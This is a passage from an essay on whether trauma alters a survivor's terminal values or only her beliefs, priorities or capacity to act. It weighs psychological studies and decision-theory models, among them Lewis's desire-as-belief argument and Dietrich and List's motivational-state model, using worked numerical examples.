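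To show that an event changed people's beliefs, researchers have to question them before it as well as after, since survivors may have differed from other people all along. In *Shattering World Assumptions* (2016), Eric Schuler and Adriel Boals questioned 882 American college students, and 511 of them again eight weeks later. Students who had meanwhile gone through an event that met an objective definition of trauma had become less optimistic about the world than students to whom nothing bad had happened. This supports Janoff-Bulman, but eight weeks is too short to show whether the change lasts.

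A study of firefighters by Richard Bryant and Rachel Guthrie, *Maladaptive Self-Appraisals Before Trauma Exposure Predict Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2007), fits her account less well. They gave trainees the Posttraumatic Cognitions Inventory before the trainees had attended any emergencies and followed up about fifty of them after four years on the job. Those who had thought badly of themselves at the start had worse post-traumatic symptoms later. If shattered optimism caused the harm, one would expect the trainees with the most optimistic views to have suffered most. Some of the dark beliefs that clinicians find in people with PTSD were probably there before the trauma. The beliefs may also have got darker, but a survivor's present outlook isn't enough to show that they changed.

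### Pessimism without a loss of motivation

People with depression often stop pursuing things. Joanne Dickson, Nicholas Moberly and Peter Kinderman tested whether this is because they no longer want them, and reported the result in the title of their 2011 paper, *Depressed People Are Not Less Motivated by Personal Goals but Are More Pessimistic About Attaining Them*. They compared about two dozen clinically depressed adults with about as many who had never been depressed. Each participant listed things they wanted to achieve or avoid, and rated how important each goal was, how likely the outcome was and how much control they had over it.

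The two groups listed similar numbers of goals of both kinds and rated them as similarly important. The depressed participants thought they were less likely to achieve what they wanted and that what they feared was more likely to happen, and they felt they had less control over either. The importance ratings correspond roughly to utility (U) in an expected utility calculation and the likelihood ratings to probability (P), so of the two, only P differed.

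The result is a good reason not to assume that inactive people have stopped caring about their goals, but it is weaker evidence than the title suggests. With groups of this size, the study could reliably detect only large differences in importance ratings. Participants also chose which goals to rate, so a woman who had stopped caring about her friends would probably have left them off her list, and she might have rated her remaining goals as highly as anyone else did. Importance ratings also don't show whether people want a goal for its own sake. Finally, the study compared depressed people with others at a single time, so it can't show how the depressed participants would have rated their goals before they fell ill.

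Economists have faced the same question with much more data. People who lived through the Great Depression are said to have avoided shares for the rest of their lives. This could be because they expected shares to do badly or because they had become less willing to bear risk. Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel investigated this in *Depression Babies* (2011), using a survey of American households' finances from 1960 to 2007. They calculated the stock-market returns that each head of household had lived through, and controlled for age, survey year and other household characteristics. People who had lived through poor returns were less likely to own shares, and those who did own shares put less of their money into them.

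Two further findings help to separate beliefs from attitudes to risk. In a survey of investors' market expectations, those with worse past experience expected lower returns, as they would if beliefs were part of the explanation. The effects also depended on the type of asset. People who had seen bonds do badly were less likely to own bonds. A general distaste for risk should affect other investments too, whereas a belief about bonds should mostly affect bonds.

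But the same people also reported less willingness to take financial risks, which looks like a change in preference. It could also reflect their beliefs, because people were asked how much risk they would take for how much return, and somebody who expects poor returns has good reason to answer "none". Malmendier and Nagel showed that beliefs account for some of the effect but could not rule out that risk preferences changed too. Very few of the people in their data had suffered anything like an assault. What carries over is the method of asking people directly what they expect and checking whether they avoid only the things they have become pessimistic about.

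### Correcting the belief

Bradley's models suggest a more direct test. Generalised conditioning is reversible as long as no possibility's probability has dropped to zero, so a person who changes her mind about the evidence can undo the attitude changes she based on it. One can therefore correct the woman's new belief and see whether her old choice comes back, as it should if that belief is all that keeps her at home.

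The test has to correct the belief far enough to bring her estimate below her threshold of 0.09. Evidence that lowers it from 0.12 to only 0.10 would leave her at home, and an observer might wrongly conclude that she no longer cares about her friends. If her estimate is already accurate, there is nothing to correct, but her friends can offer to drive her home, which removes the danger that evening without changing her view of the streets.

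A more serious weakness is that a person can accept a statistic and still feel in danger. In *Alief and Belief* (2008), the philosopher Tamar Gendler describes visitors to a glass walkway above the Grand Canyon who tremble even though they are sure it will hold them. She calls this automatic response an "alief" to distinguish it from what the visitors believe. Similarly, the woman might accept the crime figures and, when asked, put her risk back at one in a hundred, but still stay at home.

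That leaves at least three explanations. Her sense of danger may be a kind of belief that figures don't change. It may be a form of panic, and so a matter of capacity. Or she may mind harm more than she used to. White and colleagues found a link between patients' recovery and their badness ratings, which gives some reason to take the last explanation seriously.

A positive result is more informative but still not conclusive. If she starts going out the week after she sees the crime figures, the simplest explanation is that her values never changed. But friends who show someone crime figures are usually also urging her to come out, and she may go to please them. Experience can also correct a belief and reduce a fear at the same time. A woman who walks home safely ten times has gathered evidence about the street and has also got used to it.

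### If valuing something is believing it good

The test assumes that beliefs and values are different. Some philosophers think that valuing something is just believing that it is good. If they are right, someone who loses a terminal value has changed a belief, and there may seem to be no distinction between a change in values and a change in beliefs.

The standard theory of rational choice is neutral about this. *Desire Beyond Belief*, by Alan Hájek and Philip Pettit, points out that its rules for belief, desire and action are perfectly compatible with Hume's view that no belief requires any particular desire. To reject Hume one has to add a further rule. The American philosopher David Lewis wrote such a rule down in *Desire as Belief* (1988) in order to refute it. For every proposition A, let A° be the proposition that A would be good. The rule is that a rational person desires A exactly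 as strongly as she believes A°:

V(A) = C(A°)

where V is her degree of desire and C her degree of belief. His argument, in the simpler form that he gave it in 1996, runs as follows:

1. The rule must hold in every rational state of mind, including the states that a person reaches by learning things.
2. Learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. (This assumption has the name Invariance.)
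3. So learning that A is true must not change her confidence that A is good either. In every rational state of mind, A and A° have to be independent.
4. But ordinary learning can destroy independence, so the rule cannot hold in every rational state.

The fourth step is easiest to see with numbers. Let A be the proposition that the woman will spend Thursday with her friends, and A° the proposition that this would be good. She gives each a probability of a half and considers them independent, so each of the four combinations has a probability of a quarter. Now she learns that at least one of the two is true. That rules out the combination in which both are false and leaves three with a probability of a third each. Her confidence that the evening would be good is now two thirds, but it is only a half on the supposition that the evening takes place. The rule therefore implies that her desire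 for the evening should drop from two thirds to a half when she learns that it will take place, whereas Invariance implies that her desire should stay the same.

*Desire Expectation Invariance* rejects the second step. On Bradley's measure of desirability, once the woman knows that she will see her friends on Thursday, being told so is no news and has a value of zero, however much she was looking forward to the evening. Invariance therefore conflicts with the decision theory within which Lewis was arguing. The paper also gives a separate refutation of any version of the rule, including Lewis's, on which things are either good or not good with nothing in between. It defends Desire-as-Expectation, the thesis that a rational person's desires depend on how good she expects things to be, and shows that this is consistent with Bayesian decision theory. According to the paper, the same argument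 also vindicates a generalised version of Lewis's rule that allows for many levels of goodness.

Other replies change a different part of the rule. Huw Price's *Defending Desire-as-Belief* (1989) makes desire match the person's confidence that A would be good on the supposition that A comes true. In the example, this confidence is one half both before and after she learns about Thursday, so the conflict disappears. Hájek and Pettit suggest that what "good" refers to may depend partly on the speaker's state of mind, much as what "here" refers to depends on where she is. The proposition A° would then change as she learns, but Lewis's argument needs it to stay the same. On balance, Lewis refuted one precise version of the idea that desires are beliefs about the good and left room for several others.

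If one of these is true, the distinction between a changed value and a changed belief becomes a distinction between two kinds of belief, about what will happen and about how good it would be. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, distinguishes uncertainty about the state of the world from uncertainty about how valuable a consequence would be, which someone may have even if she knows what the consequence is. He criticises standard Bayesian theory for covering only the first. Thoma (2021) notes that many decision theorists regard preferences as a kind of judgement and that Bradley defends this view at unusual length. Someone who holds this view can still accept that crime figures bear on whether the woman will get home safely but not on whether an evening with friends is worth having. Correcting her estimate of the risk would still bring her back if that estimate was what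 had changed, but not if she had come to think company worthless.

Followers of Hume hold that her friends can legitimately correct her factual beliefs but not her ultimate preferences. But if her indifference to company is a belief about what is good, it might be mistaken, and her friends could argue with her about it without merely imposing their own wishes on her.

The belief-correction test would also be harder to interpret when the belief concerns the survivor's own worth. Suppose a man stopped looking after himself after the war because he had come to believe he was worthless. A therapist persuades him otherwise, and he starts to eat properly and see a doctor. If his low opinion of himself was only a belief, he had cared about his own welfare throughout. But if thinking himself worthless was the same as ceasing to care about himself for his own sake, he had lost a terminal value and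 the therapist has restored it.

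## Changed priorities among the same goals

After the assault, the woman may tell her friends that safety comes first now. She could mean three things, and in two of them she still gives safety the same weight relative to company as she did before.

A means to safety may matter more to her because her beliefs have changed. Suppose she counts harm as −100 and a taxi fare as −1, and a taxi home halves the risk of harm. When she put the risk at 0.01, halving it was worth 0.5, less than the fare, so she walked. Now she puts the risk at 0.12, and halving it is worth 6. Going out scores −3 on foot and 2 by taxi, so she goes only if she can get a taxi. Taxis have become a priority, although she minds harm no more than she used to.

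Safety itself may also have become more urgent because she has less of it. Suppose that numbers can express how much company and how much safety she has, and that her utility is

U = ln(company) + ln(safety)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more and more slowly, so an extra unit of either good adds less the more of it she already has. For small changes, an extra unit of safety adds 1/safety to her utility. With safety at 10, that comes to 0.1. If her attacker is still at large and her safety has dropped to 2, an extra unit is worth 0.5. Company is still at 10, where an extra unit is worth 0.1, so she would now give up five units of company for a unit of safety, where she used to give up one. The formula is the same, and she has revalued nothing. (The rate of five holds only for small exchanges. To raise her safety all the way from 2 to 3 she would give up 3.3 units of company,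 because safety becomes less urgent as she regains it and company becomes scarcer.)

A further loss also lowers her utility more when she has little safety left. Falling from 10 to 9 lowers it by 0.11, while falling from 2 to 1 lowers it by 0.69. White and colleagues found that patients with PTSD expected a future trauma to be worse than other people did, but the patients need not have had unusual values, because another trauma might really have harmed some of them more.

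Finally, she might trade the two goods at a new rate even though her circumstances haven't changed. Suppose her safety is still 10, but her utility is now ln(company) + 5 × ln(safety). An extra unit of safety is again worth 0.5, and she would again give up five units of company for it. From here on, "reweighting" means only this kind of change. Her new trade-off rate alone doesn't show whether her circumstances or her weights have changed. Surveys in which people rate safety as more important after an attack have the same problem.

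### Whether reweighting changes terminal values

If terminal values are a list of ends, reweighting leaves them intact, because company and safety are both still on the woman's list. If they are a ranking of complete outcomes, reweighting changes them. For example, a year in which she stays at home every evening is worth 0. If harm is worth −100 and the values of the evenings add up, a year of 51 evenings out, one of which ends in harm, is worth 51 × 9 − 100 = 359, and she prefers it to the year at home. If harm is worth −1,200, the sociable year is worth −741, and she prefers the year at home. Her beliefs about risk play no part in the reversal, because what happens in each year is already specified.

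A fall in safety does not change how she ranks complete outcomes. A complete outcome includes how safe she is, so when her attacker is at large, she is living through an outcome that she always ranked low.

Decision theorists have good reasons to prefer the ranking to the list. On the standard view, as Dietrich and List describe it, an agent may change her preferences over actions but never her preferences over fully specified outcomes. An agent who reweights her goals breaks that rule as clearly as one who loses a goal. A list also omits much of what makes people's values differ. Two men may both care about their own comfort and about strangers' lives, though one would let a stranger die for a softer bed. And a list can change when behaviour doesn't. Suppose the value the woman puts on an evening's company falls from 10 to 1 and later to 0. She stops going out after the first fall, but company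 leaves her list only after the second.

One argument for the list is that weights change often. People care more about quiet when they are tired and more about money in middle age, and some of these shifts are probably reweightings. If each one counted as a change in terminal values, nearly everybody's would be changing all the time, and the term would no longer distinguish the woman for whom company has come to mean nothing. Ranking complete outcomes is also a lot to expect of a mind. Strohmaier and Messerli think it unlikely that anyone has a definite preference for every possible comparison, and they count it as a preference change when somebody browsing a film service settles on an order she didn't have before. The woman who was assaulted may never have had a rate at which she would give up company for safety. If so, the assault made her choose one for the first time.

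The two conventions suit different questions. Friends who want to know whether there is any point in inviting her need the list, because a woman who still values company at all may accept a visit or a lift home. A sister who has to make decisions for her based on her wishes before the assault needs the ranking, because the list doesn't show how much risk the woman would have accepted for an evening out. Defining a terminal value as something a person values for its own sake fits the list. By that definition, a woman whose values have only been reweighted has lost no terminal value, though her utility function has changed.

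### When a known danger starts to count

She may also have known about the danger all along and only now begun to take it into account. Dietrich and List have a model of preference with room for this. It has three parts:

- the properties of each option, such as being sweet or being dangerous;
- the agent's motivational state, M, which is the set of properties that currently move her;
- a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties and stays the same when M changes.

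The agent likes option x at least as much as option y if and only if

{properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}

where ≥ stands for the weighing relation. Their example is a choice among cakes. Suppose someone ranks "sweet and healthy" above "healthy", "healthy" above "sweet", and "sweet" above neither. If both properties move her, she prefers a plain healthy cake to a sweet unhealthy one. If only sweetness moves her, she prefers the sweet one, and if neither does, she doesn't mind which cake she gets. Her preferences differ from one state to the next, but a single weighing relation accounts for all of them.

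For the woman, an evening out has the properties "with friends" and "dangerous", a friend's visit has only "with friends", and an evening alone has neither. Suppose she ranks having only "with friends" first, neither property second, and both last. Before the assault, only "with friends" moved her, so an evening out was as good as a visit and better than an evening alone. After the assault, "dangerous" moves her too, so a visit comes first, an evening alone second and an evening out last. She needn't have raised her estimate of the risk, and her weighing relation hasn't changed. If the danger had moved her a year earlier, she would have stayed in then.

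A rival model by Dick de Jongh and Fenrong Liu, which Dietrich and List discuss, explains the same behaviour differently. In that model a person ranks single properties by priority and chooses between two options by the highest-ranked property on which they differ. Her preferences change only if the ranking does. The woman must therefore have moved "safe" above "with friends", an extreme reweighting. If her preferences changed back and forth without her learning anything new, that would count against this explanation and in favour of Dietrich and List's model. For example, she might agree to a late dinner while absorbed in planning a friend's birthday, then cancel when it gets dark and she thinks of the walk home.

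Dietrich and List's assumptions provide a further check: when someone starts to care about a new property, her preference between two options that both lack it should stay the same. Lunch with a friend in the woman's own kitchen is no more dangerous than lunch there alone. If danger is the only new thing she cares about, she should still prefer to eat with the friend. If she doesn't, something else has changed too.

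That something else might again be her motivational state, because properties can drop out of it. Dietrich and List mention a person who, after having gallstones, chooses food by whether it is healthy and may have lost all interest in rich flavours. Similarly, if danger is the only property that moves the woman, she will be indifferent between a friend's visit and an evening alone, just as she would be if company had become worthless to her. So her refusal of a visit is weaker evidence of a lost terminal value than it first appears. On this model, she would still prefer company if it moved her again. An old photograph or a friend's voice on the phone might be enough to make it do so, whereas no reminder would restore the preference if her weighing relation had changed.

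The model's weakness is that a theorist can explain almost any choice afterwards by picking suitable properties. Dietrich and List reply that the model becomes testable once a theorist says in advance which properties move a person in which situations, or how many can move her at once. If the limit is three, for instance, she can sort her options into no more than 2³ = 8 levels. They leave it to psychologists to find out what makes a property move someone, whether attention, emotion, understanding or mere awareness. But they don't test the model against its rivals, and they assume, rather than show, that the weighing relation is stable, though a severe trauma might alter it.

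### Priorities and the time people think they have

The psychologist Laura Carstensen and her colleagues have studied a shift in priorities that experimenters can bring about and undo. According to their socioemotional selectivity theory, people who expect a long future want to explore and learn, while people who think their time is short prefer what is emotionally meaningful now. The theory implies that older people favour family and old friends because they have less time left, and that a young person with equally little time would make the same choice.

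The theory can hold even if nobody's ends change, because a new belief about how much time is left can change the value of a means. Suppose half an hour with a close relative is worth 5, while half an hour with a promising acquaintance is worth 1, plus 0.2 for each year in which a friendship might develop. Someone who expects to live another fifty years should choose the acquaintance, because that half hour is worth 11. Someone who expects to live another five should choose the relative, because half an hour with the acquaintance is worth only 2.

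In the standard task, people imagine that they have half an hour free and choose whom to spend it with: a member of their immediate family, a recent acquaintance they seem to have much in common with, or the author of a book they have read. Older people choose the familiar partner more often than younger people do. *Influence of time on social preferences* (Fung, Carstensen and Lutz, 1999) reports that this bias disappeared, but did not reverse, when older people imagined an expansive future. When people imagined that their time was limited, both young and old preferred familiar partners.

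Events outside the laboratory had similar effects. Fung and colleagues studied the 1997 handover of Hong Kong to China, which they treated as a limit on time because it ended a political era. A year before the handover, only older people there preferred familiar partners. Two months before it, younger people did too, but a year after it, only older people did. Fung and Carstensen later found that young people's preferences resembled those of older people shortly after the September 11, 2001 attacks in the United States and during the 2003 SARS epidemic in Hong Kong.

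Jiang and Carstensen (2023) made a larger comparison in *COVID-19 reduced age differences in social motivation*. They gave the task to four separate samples of American adults, two at the first peak of the pandemic and two after vaccines became available. The table shows the share who chose the family member.

| Survey | People | Aged 18–35 | Aged 36–59 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020, first peak | 254 | 66% | 71% | 77% |
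| May 2020, first peak | 577 | 65% | 67% | 72% |
| March 2021, vaccines available | 527 | 58% | 71% | 73% |
| June 2021, vaccines available | 490 | 51% | 63% | 71% |

The differences between age groups were not statistically significant in 2020 but were in 2021. Jiang and Carstensen conclude that the threat to life led young people to adopt the priorities of older people, and that vaccines led them to return to their earlier priorities.

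The figures support this less firmly than the conclusion suggests. The gap between the youngest and oldest groups was 11 points in April 2020, which was not significant, and 15 points in March 2021, which was significant in a sample twice the size. Jiang and Carstensen tested for a gap in each survey separately, which doesn't establish that the gap grew. They acknowledge that they had no pre-pandemic survey and did not ask people how much time they thought they had left. The wording of the task also allows another explanation. The family member was someone the respondent had "not recently seen", and in the spring of 2020 many people had been cut off from their families. If time with relatives was scarce, seeing them would have been more urgent even for people who expected to live to ninety.

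Under either explanation, young people could still have changed their choices without changing their ultimate goals. The theory's claims about wellbeing are more doubtful. Chu and Carstensen (2022), in *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory*, note that in several studies people who felt they had little time left were no happier than others, and in some they were less happy.

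### Restoring the old circumstances

The time-horizon studies suggest testing survivors of trauma by restoring their old circumstances and seeing whether their old priorities return. If the woman's safety rises from 2 back to 10 and her utility function never changed, she will again exchange company and safety one for one. If she has reweighted the two goals, she will still give up five units of company for one of safety.

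When the old priorities do return, the simplest explanation is that neither her ends nor her weights had changed, though her weights may instead have changed with the danger and changed back when it passed. In Fung and colleagues' experiment, older people briefly imagined having longer to live, which is unlikely to have altered what they ultimately wanted. More probably, the exercise brought out a preference they already had for that situation. A therapist could ask the woman what she would do if she were certain of getting home safely, although she may be too frightened to imagine it.

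When people are ill, we can often only imagine running the test. *Socio-Emotional Selectivity in Patients With Severe Chronic or Life-Threatening Conditions* (Ingwald, Mussehl and Gaschler, 2026) reviews thirteen studies of people with cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Patients put close relationships first, more strongly as their illness advanced. We would expect this if having less time left changes priorities, but nobody can give a dying patient a long future again to see whether she regains her interest in strangers. Patients with Alzheimer's disease may also drop acquaintances because they no longer remember them.

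Suppose the woman moves to a quiet town. She accepts that her risk is back to one in a hundred, but three years later she still turns down every evening out that would end in a walk home. Reweighting would explain this, but so would several other things.

Circumstances may be back to normal for other people but not for her. In June 2021, Jiang and Carstensen found the usual age difference among people who were fully vaccinated, but no significant one among the 142 who were not. This suggests that the young people in the smaller group kept their pandemic priorities because they were still exposed to the virus, but only 57% of them chose the family member, well below the 65% and 66% of young people who did so at the peak. The gap between young and old was 8 points in this group and 24 points among the fully vaccinated. Half of the difference between these gaps came from the older people, 65%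 of whom chose family, against 73% of fully vaccinated people their age. With so few people in the smaller group, either age group's figure could be due to chance.

She may also have learned from the assault that being attacked is far worse than she had supposed. She would still know this after moving, so her priorities would stay changed even though her ends and the weights she gives them had remained the same throughout.

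A lack of capacity can also keep priorities from following circumstances. *Time perspective and social preference in older and younger adults* (2016) reports two experiments, one with 101 younger adults and one with 42 younger and 39 older adults. Limited time increased people's preference for close partners over knowledgeable ones, but only when their self-regulatory fatigue was low, meaning that they had not used up their ability to control their own responses. In the second experiment, the fatigued younger adults preferred close partners whether or not time was limited. An observer who tried to restore their old priorities by giving them more time would have seen no effect and might have blamed their values. Exhaustion is common after trauma, so the woman should take the test when she is rested.

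Her years alone allow a stricter test. Suppose her safety has returned to 10, but her company has fallen from 10 to 2 because her old friends are far away. Under the original utility function, an extra unit of company is now worth 0.5 and an extra unit of safety 0.1. She should therefore want company more than she did before the assault, and be willing to give up about five units of safety for one of company. If she is rested, believes the streets are safe and still won't accept a small risk for an evening with friends, her refusal is stronger evidence of reweighting than it would be if she had kept her friends.

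## Changed capacity to feel and to act

The woman who panics at the door stays at home even though everything she values and believes favours going out. A change in capacity like hers interferes with a person's ability to act on her values and beliefs.

After trauma, a person may have trouble feeling or acting on a value for at least four reasons: avoidance driven by fear, poor attention and planning, lack of energy, and emotional numbing. If the person still holds the value, the signs of it should differ in each case.

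### Four kinds of incapacity

Frightened people may avoid their own thoughts and feelings as well as places, which psychologists call experiential avoidance. A woman who has been assaulted may dread what she will feel if her friends mention it, and so refuse to let them visit her at home as firmly as she refuses an evening out. If she still values their company, she will probably miss them, keep making plans that she later cancels, and accept an invitation that leaves out the part she dreads, such as a film with no conversation afterwards.

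Poor attention and planning should make her erratic rather than consistently unsociable. She forgets to answer messages, mixes up dates and never gets as far as choosing a restaurant. Researchers who model choices call this decision variability, meaning how often people's choices depart from what they expect to be rewarding. *Challenging the negative learning bias hypothesis of depression* treats high variability as a possible sign of "poor ability to translate value into action". If she still values company, she should come along gladly when her friends fix the date, book the table and ring her doorbell.

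Exhaustion fits the definition less well. Suppose the effort of going out rises from 1 to 10. Going out then scores 10 − 1 − 10 = −1, and she is right to stay in. Her action still follows her values, but the same evening now takes more energy than she can spare. This counts as a change in capacity because her resources have shrunk and she still cares about her friends as much as before.

An observer who sees that a person won't make an effort can't tell why from that alone. *The anatomy of apathy* points out that the action may have become harder, the reward may have become less attractive, or both. Researchers can separate these explanations in animals. In a maze described in *Neurochemical drivers of effort*, an animal can climb a barrier to reach very good food or walk down an open arm to poorer food. An animal that chooses the poorer food may have lost its energy or its preference for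 the better food. If it chooses the better food after researchers remove the barrier, it still prefers that food.

General exhaustion should also reduce effort on other activities. Short-term stress doesn't seem to have such a general effect. In *Acute stress promotes effort mobilization for safety-related goals*, an experiment with 84 people, stressed volunteers were about as willing as others to exert physical force for rewards. The main finding was that stress made people work harder for safety. If the woman is too tired to see her friends but spends the weekend fitting new locks, a lack of energy is a poor explanation. She more likely gives safety more weight or believes she is in more danger.

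Numbing is the hardest of the four to interpret because it may stop a person from wanting to act as well as from acting. *Altered amygdala and striatal responsivity and prediction error encoding* describes it as a loss of positive emotion and interest, along with a feeling of detachment from other people.

### What people value and what they do about it

One way to look for a surviving value is to ask people separately what matters to them and how far they live by it. *The Valued Living Questionnaire*, by Wilson, Sandoz and colleagues, does this for ten areas of life, such as family, friendship, work and physical self-care. People rate each area on a ten-point scale, first for importance and then for how consistently they acted on their values there in the past week. The questionnaire comes from acceptance and commitment therapy, a talking treatment that teaches people to pursue what they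 value even while painful feelings persist.

A woman who cannot act on her values might rate friendship 10 for importance and 4 for consistency. Another woman, who cares less about friendship but sees plenty of people, might rate it 5 and 8. Researchers calculate the questionnaire's main score by multiplying the two ratings for each area and averaging the products. Both women get 40 for friendship, so the main score doesn't distinguish them. Researchers need to see the two ratings separately to tell whether a value has survived.

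A gap between importance and consistency ratings does not by itself indicate incapacity. Wilson and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 253 American students, few of whom were in treatment, and their importance ratings totalled 87 out of 100 on average, against 72 for consistency. *Validation of the Chinese version of the Valued Living Questionnaire* reports that importance ratings were also steadier when people retook the original version, with a reliability of 0.90 against 0.58 for consistency, where 1 is perfect agreement. One would expect this if values last while behaviour varies from week to week, but people may also be repeating what they think they ought to care about.

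Studies of traumatised people give only limited evidence about which rating falls. *Posttraumatic Stress Symptom Severity and Functional Impairment in a Trauma-Exposed Sample* (Donahue, Khan and colleagues, 2017) found that how far people lived by their values was related to how impaired they were in daily life, even after allowing for the severity of their symptoms. But this doesn't show whether the more impaired people cared less about their values or only acted on them less.

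*The role of value importance and success in understanding suicidal ideation* (Behraini, Devore and colleagues, 2013) measured the importance of values separately from success in acting on them, in 122 American veterans. Veterans who could identify important values had lower odds of suicidal thoughts, and so did veterans who acted on theirs. So veterans differed in both importance and action, but the study didn't measure whether either had changed over time. Its measure is also poorly suited to finding a lost value. In the version that *Protocol for a Phase Two, Parallel Three-Armed Non-inferiority Randomized Controlled Trial* describes, people sort 60 principles, pick the ten that matter most and rate only those. A veteran who had stopped caring about his friends could leave friendship out, just as the depressed people who chose which goals to rate could leave out goals they had stopped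 caring about.

The most suggestive observation is from Wilson and colleagues, who have seen therapy clients rate their values highly at first, lower those ratings when they notice how far their lives depart from their values, and raise them again as they improve. They give no figures, and nothing indicates that these clients were trauma survivors. If the pattern is common, some people may play down a value because failing to live by it hurts, and on a questionnaire given in the middle of therapy, a temporary drop in ratings would look like the loss of a value.

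Incapacity can also distort the measurement. *Does Integrating Cognitive and Psychological Interventions Enhance Wellbeing After Acquired Brain Injury?* introduced a simpler version of the questionnaire, with pictures and examples, after evidence that people with brain injuries repeatedly misunderstood the original.

### Weaker rewards or slower learning

Other researchers infer what has changed from people's choices instead of asking them. Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013) used this approach in *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning* to investigate what underlies anhedonia, the loss of pleasure common in depression. A person with anhedonia may enjoy rewards less, or may enjoy them just as much but be slow to learn where to find them.

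They pooled 392 sessions of one task, with 313 participants. A cartoon face appeared on a screen without a mouth, and then for a tenth of a second with one, either long or slightly shorter. Participants pressed a key to say which. Correct answers for one length earned money 75% of the time, and correct answers for the other only 30%, so it paid to favour the better-rewarded answer when in doubt. The model behind the analysis assumes that people update an expectation, Q, after each try:

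error = ρ × r − Q

new Q = old Q + ε × error

Here r is 1 if a reward comes and 0 if it doesn't. Reward sensitivity, ρ, is how much a reward is worth to the person, and the learning rate, ε, is the share of each error that she uses to update her expectation.

Suppose two women at first expect nothing from a new group of friends and then have a rewarding evening with them every week. One has a sensitivity of 10 and a learning rate of 0.1. The other has a sensitivity of 3 and a learning rate of 0.5. After three evenings their expectations are almost the same, at 2.7 and 2.6. After twenty, the first woman expects 8.8 and the second 3.0, because sensitivity determines the level at which expectations settle, while the learning rate determines how quickly they get there.

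In the pooled data, people who reported more anhedonia had lower reward sensitivity, but anhedonia was not linked to learning rate. Lower sensitivity also explained the behaviour of patients with major depression better than slower learning did. A low dose of pramipexole, a drug that acts on the dopamine system, mainly slowed learning instead. Stress, which the experimenters induced by threatening electric shocks they never gave, seemed to affect both sensitivity and learning.

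These results are less firm than they sound. Estimates of the two parameters correlated at −0.41, partly because a rise in one can make up for a fall in the other. Huys and colleagues also found no strong evidence that any two groups differed in either parameter, so their comparison shows only which explanation is better if there is a difference. The stress result is the least certain, because 58 of the 63 sessions in which the model predicted choices no better than chance came from the stress experiment.

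Later findings conflict. *Depression is associated with reduced outcome sensitivity* (Pulcu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports the result in its title from a different task with 119 people. But *A primer on the use of computational modelling to investigate affective states* cites a meta-analysis of mood and anxiety disorders by Pike and Robinson that found no reliable difference in reward sensitivity. Patients instead learned more slowly about rewards and faster about punishments. In *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change*, depressed people with more anhedonia learned more slowly and were, if anything, more sensitive to outcomes.

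There is decent evidence that something about reward changes in PTSD, but less evidence about what changes. Patients are less satisfied with rewards than other people and make less effort to get them, according to the review *Emotion and cognition interactions in PTSD*. One study also found less activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, when patients won. *Altered amygdala and striatal responsivity* finds, as its full title indicates, that the brain also responds differently to errors of expectation in people with psychiatric disorders after trauma. But Huys and colleagues note that a change in either reward sensitivity or learning will alter a brain signal that follows such errors.

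Even a solid finding of reduced sensitivity would not tell us that people value the reward less. *Challenging the negative learning bias hypothesis* lists Huys and colleagues' study among those that found greater decision variability, which would be a failure to act on values. The same data can support both descriptions, because many models of this type put the probability of choosing A over B at

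1 / (1 + e^(−β × (Q_A − Q_B)))

where β measures how closely choices follow expectations. Suppose seeing friends has an advantage of 2 over staying in, and β is 1. The woman then goes on 88% of occasions. If her reward sensitivity halves, the advantage eventually falls to 1 and she goes on 73%. If β halves instead, she also goes on 73%, though company is worth as much to her as before. Huys and colleagues limit this problem by estimating separately how well people follow the task's instructions, since general carelessness should affect that too. Most everyday behaviour comes with no such check.

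### What returns after treatment

If someone's old interests return when a therapist treats a disorder, she may have valued them all along. Grau (2021), in *The Impact of Change in Self-Compassion, Psychological Inflexibility, and Interpersonal Courage*, studied 537 patients in a PTSD programme that relied on exposure, in which patients face what they fear until it frightens them less. Patients showed clinically meaningful change in how far they lived by their values, as well as in symptoms, shame and quality of life. All of them went through the programme, so some of the improvement may have come from the passage of time or from daily company.

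In *Effectiveness of Acceptance and Commitment Therapy as a Treatment*, Bluett (2017) enrolled 33 veterans who had already completed a standard treatment in an eight-week group course. About 65% met the criterion for response, a five-point change in PTSD symptoms, and valued living improved. A month later, most of the gains had disappeared. If valued living was among them, a change in capacity explains this pattern better than a change in values. People rarely regain an ultimate value for eight weeks and then lose it, but their ability to act on one may well depend on a weekly group.

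Neither result shows for certain that an old value survived. Results from acceptance and commitment therapy are hard to interpret because therapists help clients choose values and commit to them, so a client who takes up friendship again may have adopted it as a new value. Exposure therapy provides better evidence because it targets fear rather than values. The best evidence would be a patient who returns to the same friends and the same choir without anyone suggesting it.

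If a patient's interest does not return after treatment, that is little evidence about whether her values have changed. *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics* reports that common antidepressants are relatively ineffective at restoring motivation. Harlé, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Neurocomputational training to boost reward learning and sensitivity in anhedonic individuals*, report that existing treatments have only modest effects on anhedonia. Treatment may therefore end a patient's nightmares but leave her as listless as before, because it did not relieve the incapacity that kept her from her friends.

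### Removing the obstacle

Friends and relatives can run a simpler test than a course of treatment. They can make it easy to do something the person has stopped doing, without removing the reason to do it, and see whether the person chooses to do it. For example, they can visit someone who is afraid to go outside, make the arrangements for someone who can't plan, or bring dinner and wash up for someone who is exhausted.

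They should also offer something equally easy that lacks what she is supposed to value. If the woman accepts a visit from her friends but would be just as happy with dinner left on the doorstep, her acceptance shows only that she likes dinner. If she wants the friends to come in, she still wants company.

Therapists sometimes pose the test as a question. Psychotherapy Academy's *Values Clarification* suggests asking clients what they would do if their struggles with the trauma were no longer a problem. The question is easy to ask, but the answer is only a prediction and may be too pessimistic. *A computational approach to understanding effort-based decision-making in depression* reports that depressed people's pleasure in the moment is relatively intact, although they learn less well from rewards and make worse decisions about them. A depressed woman who says she wouldn't enjoy a visit may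 therefore enjoy it when it happens, so arranging one is a better test than asking her.

A refusal proves little if several obstacles are in the way. Bringing the friends to the house means she doesn't have to face the street, but she may also be worn out or dread their questions. Acceptance can mislead too, because she may say yes to please them. Participants in a laboratory may likewise work hard to please the experimenter when a task openly offers more money for more effort, so *Major depression symptom severity associations with willingness to exert effort* uses how people forage to infer how much effort deters them. Friends can similarly find out what she does when nobody is watching or asking.

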